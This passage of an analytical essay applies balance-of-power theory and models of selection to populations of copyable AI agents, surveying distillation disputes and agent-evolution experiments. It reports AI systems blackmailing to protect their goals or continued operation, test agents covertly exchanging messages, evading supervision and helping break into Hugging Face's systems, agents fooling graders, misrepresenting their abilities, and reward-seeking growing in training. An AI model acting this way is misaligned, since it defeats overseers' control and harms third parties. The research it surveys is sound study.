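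In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Cederman objected that theorists usually treat states as fixed units and ignore how they form and disappear. In his models, the actors emerge from the process. The objection applies directly to Waltz, who explained how states behave under a given structure but said less about how their behaviour might reduce the number of states to one.

A model simple enough to solve on paper shows the basic difficulty. Suppose six states have ten provinces each. Every war is between two surviving states, each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes one province from the loser. No state has an advantage, but if the wars continue, one state will eventually hold all sixty provinces.

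The balance does not last, because wars tend to raise the sum of the squares of the states' sizes. If one state has a provinces and the other has b, the war is equally likely to leave them with a + 1 and b − 1 or with a − 1 and b + 1. On average, the sum of their squares rises from a² + b² to a² + b² + 2. With six states of 10 provinces each, the sum for the whole system starts at 6 × 10², or 600. It keeps rising on average until one state owns all 60 provinces, when it reaches 60², or 3,600. At two per war, the increase of 3,000 takes 1,500 wars on average.

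One state is then bound to end up with everything, even though none is better at war than the others. Each of the six has a one-in-six chance of being the survivor. The system lasts about 1,500 years with one war a year and about 150 years with ten.

Balancing changes a state's odds of winning a war. As a simple case, take two states with ten provinces each, and suppose that after one pulls ahead, its chance of winning the next war is no longer even. The chance might be higher because conquered provinces supply soldiers and taxes, or lower because the weaker state mobilises more of its people or gets help from abroad.

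| Chance that the larger state wins each war | Average number of wars until one state owns everything |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 40% | 630 |
| 30% | 12,500 |

With a war every five years, the first system lasts about two centuries and the last about sixty thousand years. The model's best defence of Waltz is that the system is in practice a stable balance if the weaker side wins clearly more than half the time. Hui describes the same contrast as one between negative feedback, where a gain provokes resistance, and positive feedback, where a gain makes the next one easier.

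But the table also shows that the two kinds of feedback are unequal. A system can spend a thousand years in the bottom row and then, if conditions change, pass through the top row in two hundred, leaving no other states to balance against the winner. In China, leaders rose and fell for some three hundred years, and Qin completed its conquest of the other states 135 years after its reforms began. A long record of balances is therefore weak evidence that the next would-be hegemon will fail, unless the conditions that defeated the earlier ones still hold.

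Units in this model never split, but real empires do. In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, villages conquer their neighbours and join them into larger units, but subordinate chiefs can also break away. Large polities repeatedly grow and then quickly collapse, so the system reaches neither a steady balance nor a permanent empire. They last longer if the richer side usually wins conflicts and if there are accepted rules for who succeeds a chief. The paper's model leaves out imitation and alliances. It suggests that hegemony may be temporary for reasons unrelated to balancing. Alexander's empire, for example, broke up because he died at 32 without an adult heir.

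Such models can also produce wars of very uneven size. Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, built a model of war and state formation to explain why real wars, like earthquakes, include many small ones and a very few enormous ones. If states are eliminated in similar bursts, a government may see almost no eliminations for generations and then several at once. It would have few earlier cases to learn from and little time to learn once the burst began, roughly as happened in China after 230 BC.

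None of these models addresses which kind of state wins out in the long run. The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica study that question in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (2011). In their model, societies with different institutions fight over resources, and those with more powerful states have an advantage. Institutions themselves spread or disappear through conflict, so of all these models it comes closest to Waltz's idea of competition. This process spreads state power, and if outsiders have little influence, the system tends towards hegemony.

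The winning institutions are not good to live under. In a simple version of the model, the hegemonic states set inefficiently high taxes and pay their officials generously, while everyone else is worse off than necessary. Selection favors societies that win conflicts, and a state that taxes its subjects heavily can spend more on fighting. Qin fits this description fairly well, since by one estimate it took nearly two-thirds of what a peasant household produced.

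The condition about outsiders may explain more of the historical record than any other factor. Outsiders can add competitors to a system that is losing them, as newcomers did in the arithmetic of selection. The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe kept its balance because powers on its edges repeatedly joined in, above all Russia and the United States. Russia's distance and winter ruined Napoleon's army in 1812, and American factories and troops helped to defeat Germany in both world wars. Qin had no neighbour of that size until after it had won. By the early twentieth century the system of states covered the whole world, so no other large outside power was left to enter it.

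## How fast could selection and imitation act on AI agents that can be copied?

A state can't duplicate itself, and it usually needs years to copy another state's methods. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing code or bargaining with other agents. Most current agents run on a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, like any other computer file. Selection and imitation could therefore change a population of agents far faster than they ever changed a system of states, though this would not necessarily lead the agents to balance.

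### What counts as a unit

Polities such as Cambodia and Hyderabad are hard to classify as states, but with AI agents it is unclear even in ordinary cases what counts as a single agent. Opening a chat with a model starts an instance, or one running copy, which ends with the chat and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If an instance opposes a stronger agent because of something its user typed, no other copy inherits that behaviour. Selection among instances has no lasting effect unless somebody uses the results to change the weights or the instructions that later instances receive.

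If the tendency to balance lies in the weights, a million instances of one model are a single variant, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Suppose that ten companies each run 100,000 instances of their own model and that five of the ten models balance. The companies replace the models that don't balance 20 per cent more often than those that do, and each replacement copies the policy of another model picked at random. By the formula for small systems, balancing takes over in only 71 per cent of cases, because the million agents amount to ten competitors. If all the agents varied independently, balancing would be practically certain to take over.

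Agents with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, tools and stored notes. A shipping firm and its customer might use the same model to negotiate with each other, but give it opposite instructions. If balancing comes from such instructions, the unit is the whole agent. For other purposes, the company that makes the model is the better unit, because it decides which models to train and sell, pays for the computers, and can go bankrupt.

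The strategy that works best for a single copy can be bad for its lineage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage of copies that must each choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that choose the task leave successors, and in the rest, only those that choose conduct do. A single copy therefore does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, and its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11 per cent. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fifth of its copies choose conduct, although the average copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

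The numbers depend on harsh assumptions, and Brennan and colleagues note that relaxing these assumptions can change the best division. The danger of uniformity applies more generally, because if every copy of a model misjudges the same aggressor, they may all lose to it at once.

Uniformity might also reduce free-riding. In the alliance of five described earlier, a state did best by staying out while the others joined. Five copies of one model with the same information will mostly make the same choice, so probably either all join and net 10 points each, or none joins and they net nothing. But copies in different positions receive different information, and one may conclude that it can safely wait. Copies that cooperate easily could also act together as one large unit, which the other agents would then need to balance against.

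### The four channels

Elimination happens when a developer withdraws a model or its users abandon it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it to paying customers within days because so many people complained. Neither decision was based on how GPT-4o treated other agents. A withdrawn model can return unchanged if its developer has kept the weights, whereas the Netherlands came back in 1945 with a different foreign policy.

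An AI agent grows by running as more copies on more computing power. A company with spare chips can start another thousand instances of a successful agent almost at once. In the short run the world's supply of chips is nearly fixed, so a variant that runs on more of them leaves fewer for the rest. An agent's share of computing power is therefore a reasonable counterpart to a state's share of power in the international system.

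Imitation takes several forms, which differ greatly in speed. Copying the weights reproduces a model perfectly, but is possible only if the developer has published them or somebody has stolen them. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, requires access only to those outputs, but the result is imperfect. Shared instructions spread fastest. A page of text telling agents to support the weaker side in any dispute could reach thousands of them in an afternoon, and those able to follow it could start immediately.

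Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes histories of the coalitions against Napoleon and probably many summaries of Waltz. A model may therefore have learned the idea of balancing before it meets a rival. Chicherin, similarly, already had a diplomat's manners when Lenin sent him to Genoa. If such agents combine against the strongest of them in their first contest, selection among agents can't be the reason. The same writing also describes successful conquerors and clever neutrals, so a model could have learned those ideas too. An experimenter who wants to detect selection has to compare later generations with the first.

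### Forty-four days

Suppose that each day, on top of normal retirements, companies retire a tenth of the agents that don't balance. They fill each vacancy by copying the remaining agents in proportion to their numbers. The selection difference is then 0.1 a day, and by the equation used earlier for states, balancing spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of agents in (ln 81)/0.1, or about 44 days. For states, with a difference of 0.002 a year, the same change would take about 2,200 years.

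There would still be about 2.2 extra retirements per place. A system of a million agents would need 2.2 million of them in six weeks, but each only requires stopping one program and starting another on the same chip. Haldane's worry about selecting for several traits at once also matters less, because eight traits could spread one after another within a year.

A selection difference of 0.1 a day is a strong assumption, however. Failing to balance can't get an agent retired unless the agent faces a contest that tests whether it balances. Such a contest needs several agents, one of them strong enough to threaten the others, and a result that affects which agents people keep. An agent that books flights or corrects code might work for years without taking part in one. If an agent faces c such contests a day, and failing to balance adds d to the chance that its owner retires it after each contest,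 the selection difference is roughly c × d per day.

| How often an agent faces a contest | Time from 10% to 90% if d is 10 points | Time from 10% to 90% if d is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 44 days | 14 months |
| Once a month | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Once a year | 44 years | 440 years |

With one contest a year, the agents are back on something like the timescale of states, no matter how cheaply anybody can copy them.

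A company could learn from contests instead of waiting for careless agents to drop out, but it would have to tell a real advantage from luck. If balancers survive 60 per cent of contests and other agents 50 per cent, a reliable comparison takes about 400 contests for each type of agent by the usual statistical standards. If the figures are 51 and 50 per cent, it takes about 40,000. A company with enough chips can simulate thousands of contests quickly, so scarce evidence need not be the obstacle to learning that Sharman found among states.

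The lessons will then be about the simulation, whose designers decide how strong the aggressor is and what happens to the losers. Successful deterrence will also be as hard to observe in the simulation as it is among states.

Frequent updates also weaken selection, as random policy changes do among states. Developers often adjust their models, and an update made for another purpose might change how an agent treats stronger rivals.

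### Selection during training

Much of the selection on AI agents happens before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring attempts. This process selects among attempts rather than agents, and almost nothing is lost when an attempt scores low.

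The equation for the spread of balancing is a simple case of replicator dynamics in evolutionary game theory, in which anything that does better than average becomes more common. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), standard learning rules approach the same dynamics as their steps become very small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use of the idea. Before reinforcement learning began, the AI model's developers measured how common various behaviours were and how much each raised the score. An equation of this kind then predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common under a given scoring rule. Behaviours that made almost no difference to the score stayed about as common as at the start.

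That last result suggests that ordinary training does little to spread balancing. A model learning to solve equations or repair software isn't rewarded for opposing a powerful rival. But a trait can also spread because it tends to occur with something the grader does reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial example in which only the quality of an answer affects its score. An unrelated trait becomes more common if good answers tend to have it and rarer if they tend to lack it, but it can't spread if no answer displays it.

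Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a general framework for such changes. Its "Trait Selection Decomposition" gives a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, a question people have mostly argued about in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Similarly, in a simpler model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

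If these predictions are right, agents trained on many kinds of contest might learn to do whatever scores well in the contest at hand rather than learn to balance. They would then balance when the grader rewards it and join the stronger side when that scores higher. The evidence that real models become reward-seekers of this kind is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that when versions of one OpenAI model were taught that their grader rewarded something other than what their users wanted, later versions followed the grader more often than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

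Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common before reinforcement learning have an advantage. An idea of balancing absorbed from history books could therefore influence a model more than its small place in those books suggests. The idea could also fade, since Brennan and colleagues find that later training on tasks alone can undo what an agent learned from people who rewarded good conduct. The reversal takes longer if the agent has had more experience with such people and remembers all of it.

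### How fast AI companies copy one another

The best evidence on the speed of imitation comes from a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese rivals of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million of the exchanges coming from one rival, MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

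MiniMax changed its source of training data in a day, but it still had to train a model on the data, test it and release it, which takes much longer. Comparing that day with the twenty years France took to create a strong general staff after its defeat by Prussia therefore exaggerates how much faster imitation has become.

How much rivals gain from distillation is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot, another of the accused, collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), enough to improve a model noticeably. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference to its next model. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' progress. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, disagree. Their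 *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, describes distillation as the core of those companies' strategy, and says that it greatly shortens development. Both Anthropic and the agencies have reasons to stress the danger, since Anthropic supports tighter limits on chip exports and the agencies want American companies to improve their defences.

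The technical limits on distillation are clearer. A company that distills a model sees its answers but not its weights, and researchers have often found that training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers unexpectedly makes the weaker model worse. Interconnects adds that reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's output cannot replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, so a company short of chips remains at a disadvantage.

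Developers can also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is the material most useful to distillers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives results from Anthropic's own tests. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic has also tried to limit open imitation. A June announcement quoted by Willison (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 will be less effective for people developing competing models, and that they will not be able to see the restriction.

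These defences create a free-rider problem much like the one in the alliance of five. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers. A company that doesn't build them keeps that revenue, and distillers blocked from one model can switch to a less protected one. Anthropic has therefore asked other developers to build similar defences.

Companies in this dispute copy what they can sell. The three campaigns mainly targeted programming, reasoning and tool use, and Anthropic warns that models distilled in this way are unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards. Claude's habits towards stronger and weaker rivals would probably spread, if at all, as a side effect of copying these capabilities. The most valuable capabilities may therefore spread well before the conduct meant to accompany them.

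### Natural selection or domestication?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known argument that selection will shape AI agents for the worse. AI systems vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others, so they meet the usual conditions for natural selection. Competition also pushes companies and armed forces to give AI systems more work and more independence. Hendrycks expected the systems that spread best to be selfish. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his colleagues defined selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A system can have such a trait without wanting anything for itself. One of their examples is a system that helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand.

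The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more people direct it, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness found in wild animals. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests a comparison with domestication. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers may similarly select AI systems for being helpful, even while racing each other. He does accept, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that Darwinian selection works in computers as well as in living things.

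Domestication describes the present situation better than natural selection does, since developers and customers decide which models to keep and copy. But breeders can also produce traits they did not want. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing, and a grader who rewards answers that look helpful may similarly encourage flattery. Domestication lasts only while people control the breeding. Dingoes probably descend from domestic dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, but they have long lived and bred without human help.

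Hendrycks and his critics disagree about relations between AI systems and people, while Waltz's argument concerns relations among competitors. Selfish agents might conquer, free-ride or join the strongest, as states have done, instead of balancing against one another. Selection for selfishness would at most satisfy Waltz's second condition, that competitors want to survive, because agents that behave as if they did would become more common. Developers may currently select against balancing, because an agent that gathers resources, or allies with other agents against a more powerful one, behaves much like the agents that safety tests are meant to catch.

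For the most part, neither of Waltz's conditions holds for AI agents today. Companies can switch their agents off, and courts and governments have authority over the companies. Most agents also don't need to keep running to do their jobs, although Brennan and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail when something threatened their goals or continued operation. They also describe an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently combine without being told to and escape supervision for a while. But these agents were not resisting a stronger one, and much of their activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded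 them.

Waltz's argument would fit much better if agents controlled their own money and computers, could copy themselves, and operated where nobody could reliably stop them or enforce their agreements. Interactions between the agents, rather than customers' preferences, would then have to determine which ones kept running. For now, companies in rival countries are closer to these conditions than their agents are. Anthropic cannot easily enforce its terms of service against a company in China, so it mainly relies on its own defences and asks others for help.

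### A winner that multiplies

Even if all these conditions held, fast copying might let one variant dominate before the others could combine against it. Suppose a variant starts with a tenth of all agents' computing power, and its growth rate is 0.1 a day higher than the others'. It would reach a third of the total in 15 days and half in 22. By the earlier calculation, a coalition that wastes half its strength must act before the leader has a third, so the other agents would have about two weeks to recognise the danger and combine, or about three weeks if their coalition wasted nothing.

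Agents that can foresee the danger and negotiate in seconds might manage that. Agents that have to learn from elimination could not, because balancing would take 44 days to spread at the same rate, and by then the leader would have nine-tenths of the computing power. Copying the leader might be quick enough if somebody published or stole its weights, though distillation would probably take too long. Even a perfect copy would leave the leader with more chips, just as Argentina remained richer than Chile after both adopted Prussian methods.

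The supply of chips also limits the leader. Its owner can copy the weights in a day, but new data centres usually take a year or more to build. To grow this quickly, the leader would have to run on chips that other companies already own. Its owner could rent those chips only as long as the companies agreed, though an agent that could break into their computers would not need their agreement.

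## What have experiments with populations of AI agents shown?

The estimate that balancing could spread through a population of AI agents in 44 days assumed a strong selection difference that nobody has measured. But researchers have run experiments on small populations in which some agents drop out and others are copied. These experiments show how quickly a trait can spread and whether one type takes over, though nearly all concern skill or cooperation rather than resistance to a stronger rival.

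### Bankruptcy without foresight

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 agents in a market that works much like Waltz's street of shoe shops. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, they multiplied two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracted one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one version of the market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

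Like Alchian's travellers leaving Chicago, the agents did not know what would let them survive. Nobody told them, or the model that reworded their prompts, how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt. Even so, over ten runs of each version, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market where mistakes cost money and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market where words cost money. Prompts in the second market came to include orders like "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell there as a side effect, because the model has to write out its working to multiply large numbers correctly.

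These changes took only 25 rounds because the markets were harsh. An agent that wrote 310 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 210 units each time and was bankrupt by the fifth round. About 50 agents per run went bankrupt in the token market, or 2.5 for each place, and about 19 in the accuracy market, or 0.9 for each place. These rates are close to the 0.8 to 2.2 deaths per place calculated for elimination among states, although some of the bankruptcies were due only to bad luck.

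The token market also left less variety than the accuracy market. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, while about five of the twenty founding lines survived in the accuracy market. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which two randomly chosen agents dropped out each round. Nearly seven lines survived in the control, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise could be chance, or the model that reworded the prompts may tend to add instructions about careful reasoning. The control suggests that selection does not account for the whole rise to 94 per cent.

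This is good evidence that elimination and copying can shape behaviour without foresight. But the agents never interacted, so none could threaten, rescue or join another. *Economy of Minds (2026)* describes a richer system, in which agents with different jobs earn money from the tasks they help to complete. Those that earn more survive longer and more often become parents of new agents. In the reported run, the agents that carried out tasks left long lines of descendants, while the planners left few. This is closer to differential growth, and the agents that succeeded were those whose work other agents needed.

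### Tournaments in which strategies multiply

Most experiments on populations of language models use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections, so cooperating may earn more points overall than defecting.

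Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, started with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten standard programs, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other agent in each of five phases. Between phases, each type gained or lost copies according to the square of its score relative to the average.

The outcome depended on how long the players could expect to keep meeting. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, ten of the twelve types were gone after three updates. Gemini, which almost always defected, ended with 16 of the 24 places, and a program that opens by defecting had the other 8. The OpenAI model cooperated 96 per cent of the time and disappeared after two updates. When the chance was 10 per cent, ten types were still present at the end. At 25 per cent, with the same models, the population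 did not change.

The rules partly explain why that last result looks like a stable balance among many types. Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the number of copies to whole agents, so a type with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third copy, or 13 per cent below average to lose one. Smaller advantages had no effect, however long they lasted. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each set of conditions only once, so luck is hard to rule out.

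In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and turned these into programs. Twelve players then competed in a tournament. After each tournament, a player chosen at random dropped out and was replaced by a clone of another, with high scorers more likely to be cloned. This tests growth more than elimination, since low scorers were no more likely to drop out. They ran each condition 100 times, and in the run they illustrate, one attitude took over after 29 replacements.

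Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players, across three styles of prompt. In the last column, each move also had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite. If attitude made no difference, the share would be 33 per cent for runs that began with equal numbers of each attitude, and 67 per cent for runs that began with eight aggressive players out of twelve.

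| Model | Equal numbers | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

Aggressive strategies were usually at a disadvantage, but the outcome depended more on the starting mix of strategies than on the choice of model. With one style of prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored better against each other than the milder ones scored against them, so milder strategies had trouble spreading in a mostly aggressive population. A mild strategy there is in a similar position to the founder of an alliance that nobody else has joined. Errors also helped the aggressive strategies, probably because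 opponents could no longer tell deliberate defections from accidental ones.

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) then tested four Chinese models. This time a single separate model turned every strategy into code, so that differences in programming skill would not distort the comparison. When runs started from equal numbers and used the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of them with Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four models averaged 5 per cent, the same as the Western models. How a population evolves therefore seems to depend on which company trained the model, but not on whether the company is Chinese or American.

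*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games (2025)* measured how three types of agent scored against each other, then used the replicator equation to calculate which would spread. In one of its games, a single type tended to take over the population from almost any starting mix.

None of these tournaments has a leader to balance against. The players start equal and meet in pairs, and they retaliate against whoever defected, not whoever is strongest. A strategy that is good at punishing defectors might be useless against a powerful agent that has so far cooperated.

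### Copying whoever earns more

Machine-learning researchers were using imitation as a practical tool long before they studied it in language models. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method in which several networks train in parallel. From time to time, a weak network copies the weights of a stronger one, changes its training settings slightly and continues training. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) used a version of this method to train a system that produces human speech.

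*Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks (2018)* describes an experiment with nine agents. After 30,000 practice episodes, each agent compared its last 3,000 scores with those of another agent picked at random. It copied the other's weights only if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. French officers in 1871 had only one lost war to learn from and could not copy the Prussian army overnight. The agents had thousands of results to compare and could copy each other immediately, but only because their designers had already decided what counted as success.

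In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how imitation affects agents whose interests conflict. They simulated 512 users, each with a strategy written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each strategy followed an instruction to look after either its user or the whole group. In every generation, the strategies played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user, picked at random, and was somewhat more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. There were 2,000 generations and 100 runs.

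One of the games is a fair model of an alliance. Everyone gains 2 points, but only if at least half the group contributes. Each contributor loses 1 point, so a free-rider always finishes 1 point ahead of a contributor in the same group. By the end, only 18 per cent of users in groups of four had chosen the public-spirited instruction, and 9 per cent in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent), the small groups reached 57 per cent and the large ones 23 per cent.

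A second game doubles every contribution and shares the result equally. A contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. Public-spirited users made up 40 per cent of the small groups and 11 per cent of the large ones, where earnings fell to 4 per cent of the scale. These results roughly match what the arithmetic of the five-state alliance predicts. Cooperation survives best where some small groups by chance consist entirely of cooperators and earn far more than the rest.

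Willis and colleagues describe where the population ends up but not how fast it gets there, though their copying rule allows a rough estimate. Suppose one type earns more than the other by a tenth of the possible range. A user of the worse type who looks at a user of the better type copies them 52.5 per cent of the time, while a user of the better type who looks at a user of the worse type copies them 47.5 per cent of the time. Most of the copying therefore cancels out, as it does among governments that can't tell which policy worked. The remaining difference of 0.05 serves as the selection difference, so the better type would need about 88 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population.

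No single type took over in these runs. In the large groups of the second game, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini held 65 per cent of the places. Occasional random changes of model or instruction kept bringing rare types back. The 2025 tournaments had no such changes and stopped only when one attitude was left, so their design guaranteed a uniform population. Whether a population of agents stays varied therefore depends heavily on where new variants come from.

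Agents can also pass on advice in words. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), 12 agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and each recipient got double what the donor gave. After each generation the richest six survived, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, donations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation had given away at least half of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Donations by Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not reliably grow, and GPT-4o agents became less generous.

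Selection may not explain all of the rise. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model's own tendencies may have made the advice more generous each time. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. The random control in the arithmetic market was meant to solve this problem.

Agents can also change without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent what they could do and won more contracts, without any of them having to drop out.

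### What the copies inherit

Selection cannot act on identical copies of a model, so Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny models that reproduce with errors. Each model writes a program that trains its successor, and any error it makes in the program becomes a mutation.

Hintze began with 100 models that copied themselves poorly, and only 5.5 per cent of their offspring were exact copies. Any offspring whose program failed to run left no descendants. For three generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models worked. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies, and all 88 working models carried the same two mutations, which had appeared in the second and third generations. Selection had acted quickly and left one family dominant. In an earlier run that rewarded fast reproduction instead, a mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the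 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Traits decay if they don't affect survival. Hintze gave another line of models 100 facts to pass on, without selecting for them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A habit of balancing could fade in the same way if agents copied each other imperfectly and went a long time without meeting a dangerous rival, though copying the weights exactly would preserve it.

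Distillation can pass on more than its users intend. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* describes experiments by Cloud and others in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote only continuations of number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats as well. This worked reliably with some OpenAI models. If the effect were general, a distilled model might pick up its teacher's attitude to rivals from data about programming. But the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it may not occur at companies that train in other ways.

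A disposition can also grow within a single model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the Apollo Research and OpenAI study mentioned earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies got documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others got documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

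An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Separate tests of programming style had the model choose between the wishes of users and those of OpenAI's leaders. These choices did not involve the grader, and they changed comparatively little. This was one run of one model, and selection acted on the model's attempts rather than on a population, so the change can't be counted in generations. The result does show that training can strengthen a general disposition that nobody set out to teach.

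### Balancing as the trait under selection

No published experiment appears to have tested whether selection favors agents that balance against the strongest. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning (2024)* probably comes closest, with a population of learning agents playing rock-paper-scissors. The agents settled into three groups, each playing one move. A few kept switching to the move that beat the largest group's, which created a new largest group and restarted the cycle. This resembles balancing in that success provokes opposition. But the agents were countering the most common move, not a powerful individual, and none needed another's help. Agents that took account of how their opponents would learn stopped cycling and mixed the three moves instead.

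Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version of their game in which an agent could give up some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of another's. They were interested in this as a way to punish meanness, but agents could see each other's resources, so they could in principle have used it to hold back the leader. The option helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents somewhat, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

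Aggression can also appear before selection has had time to act. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive. The attacks stopped when all the agents survived and competed only to reproduce. According to the paper, both results occurred because the description of the situation brought out what the model had learned in its original training.

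### A direct test

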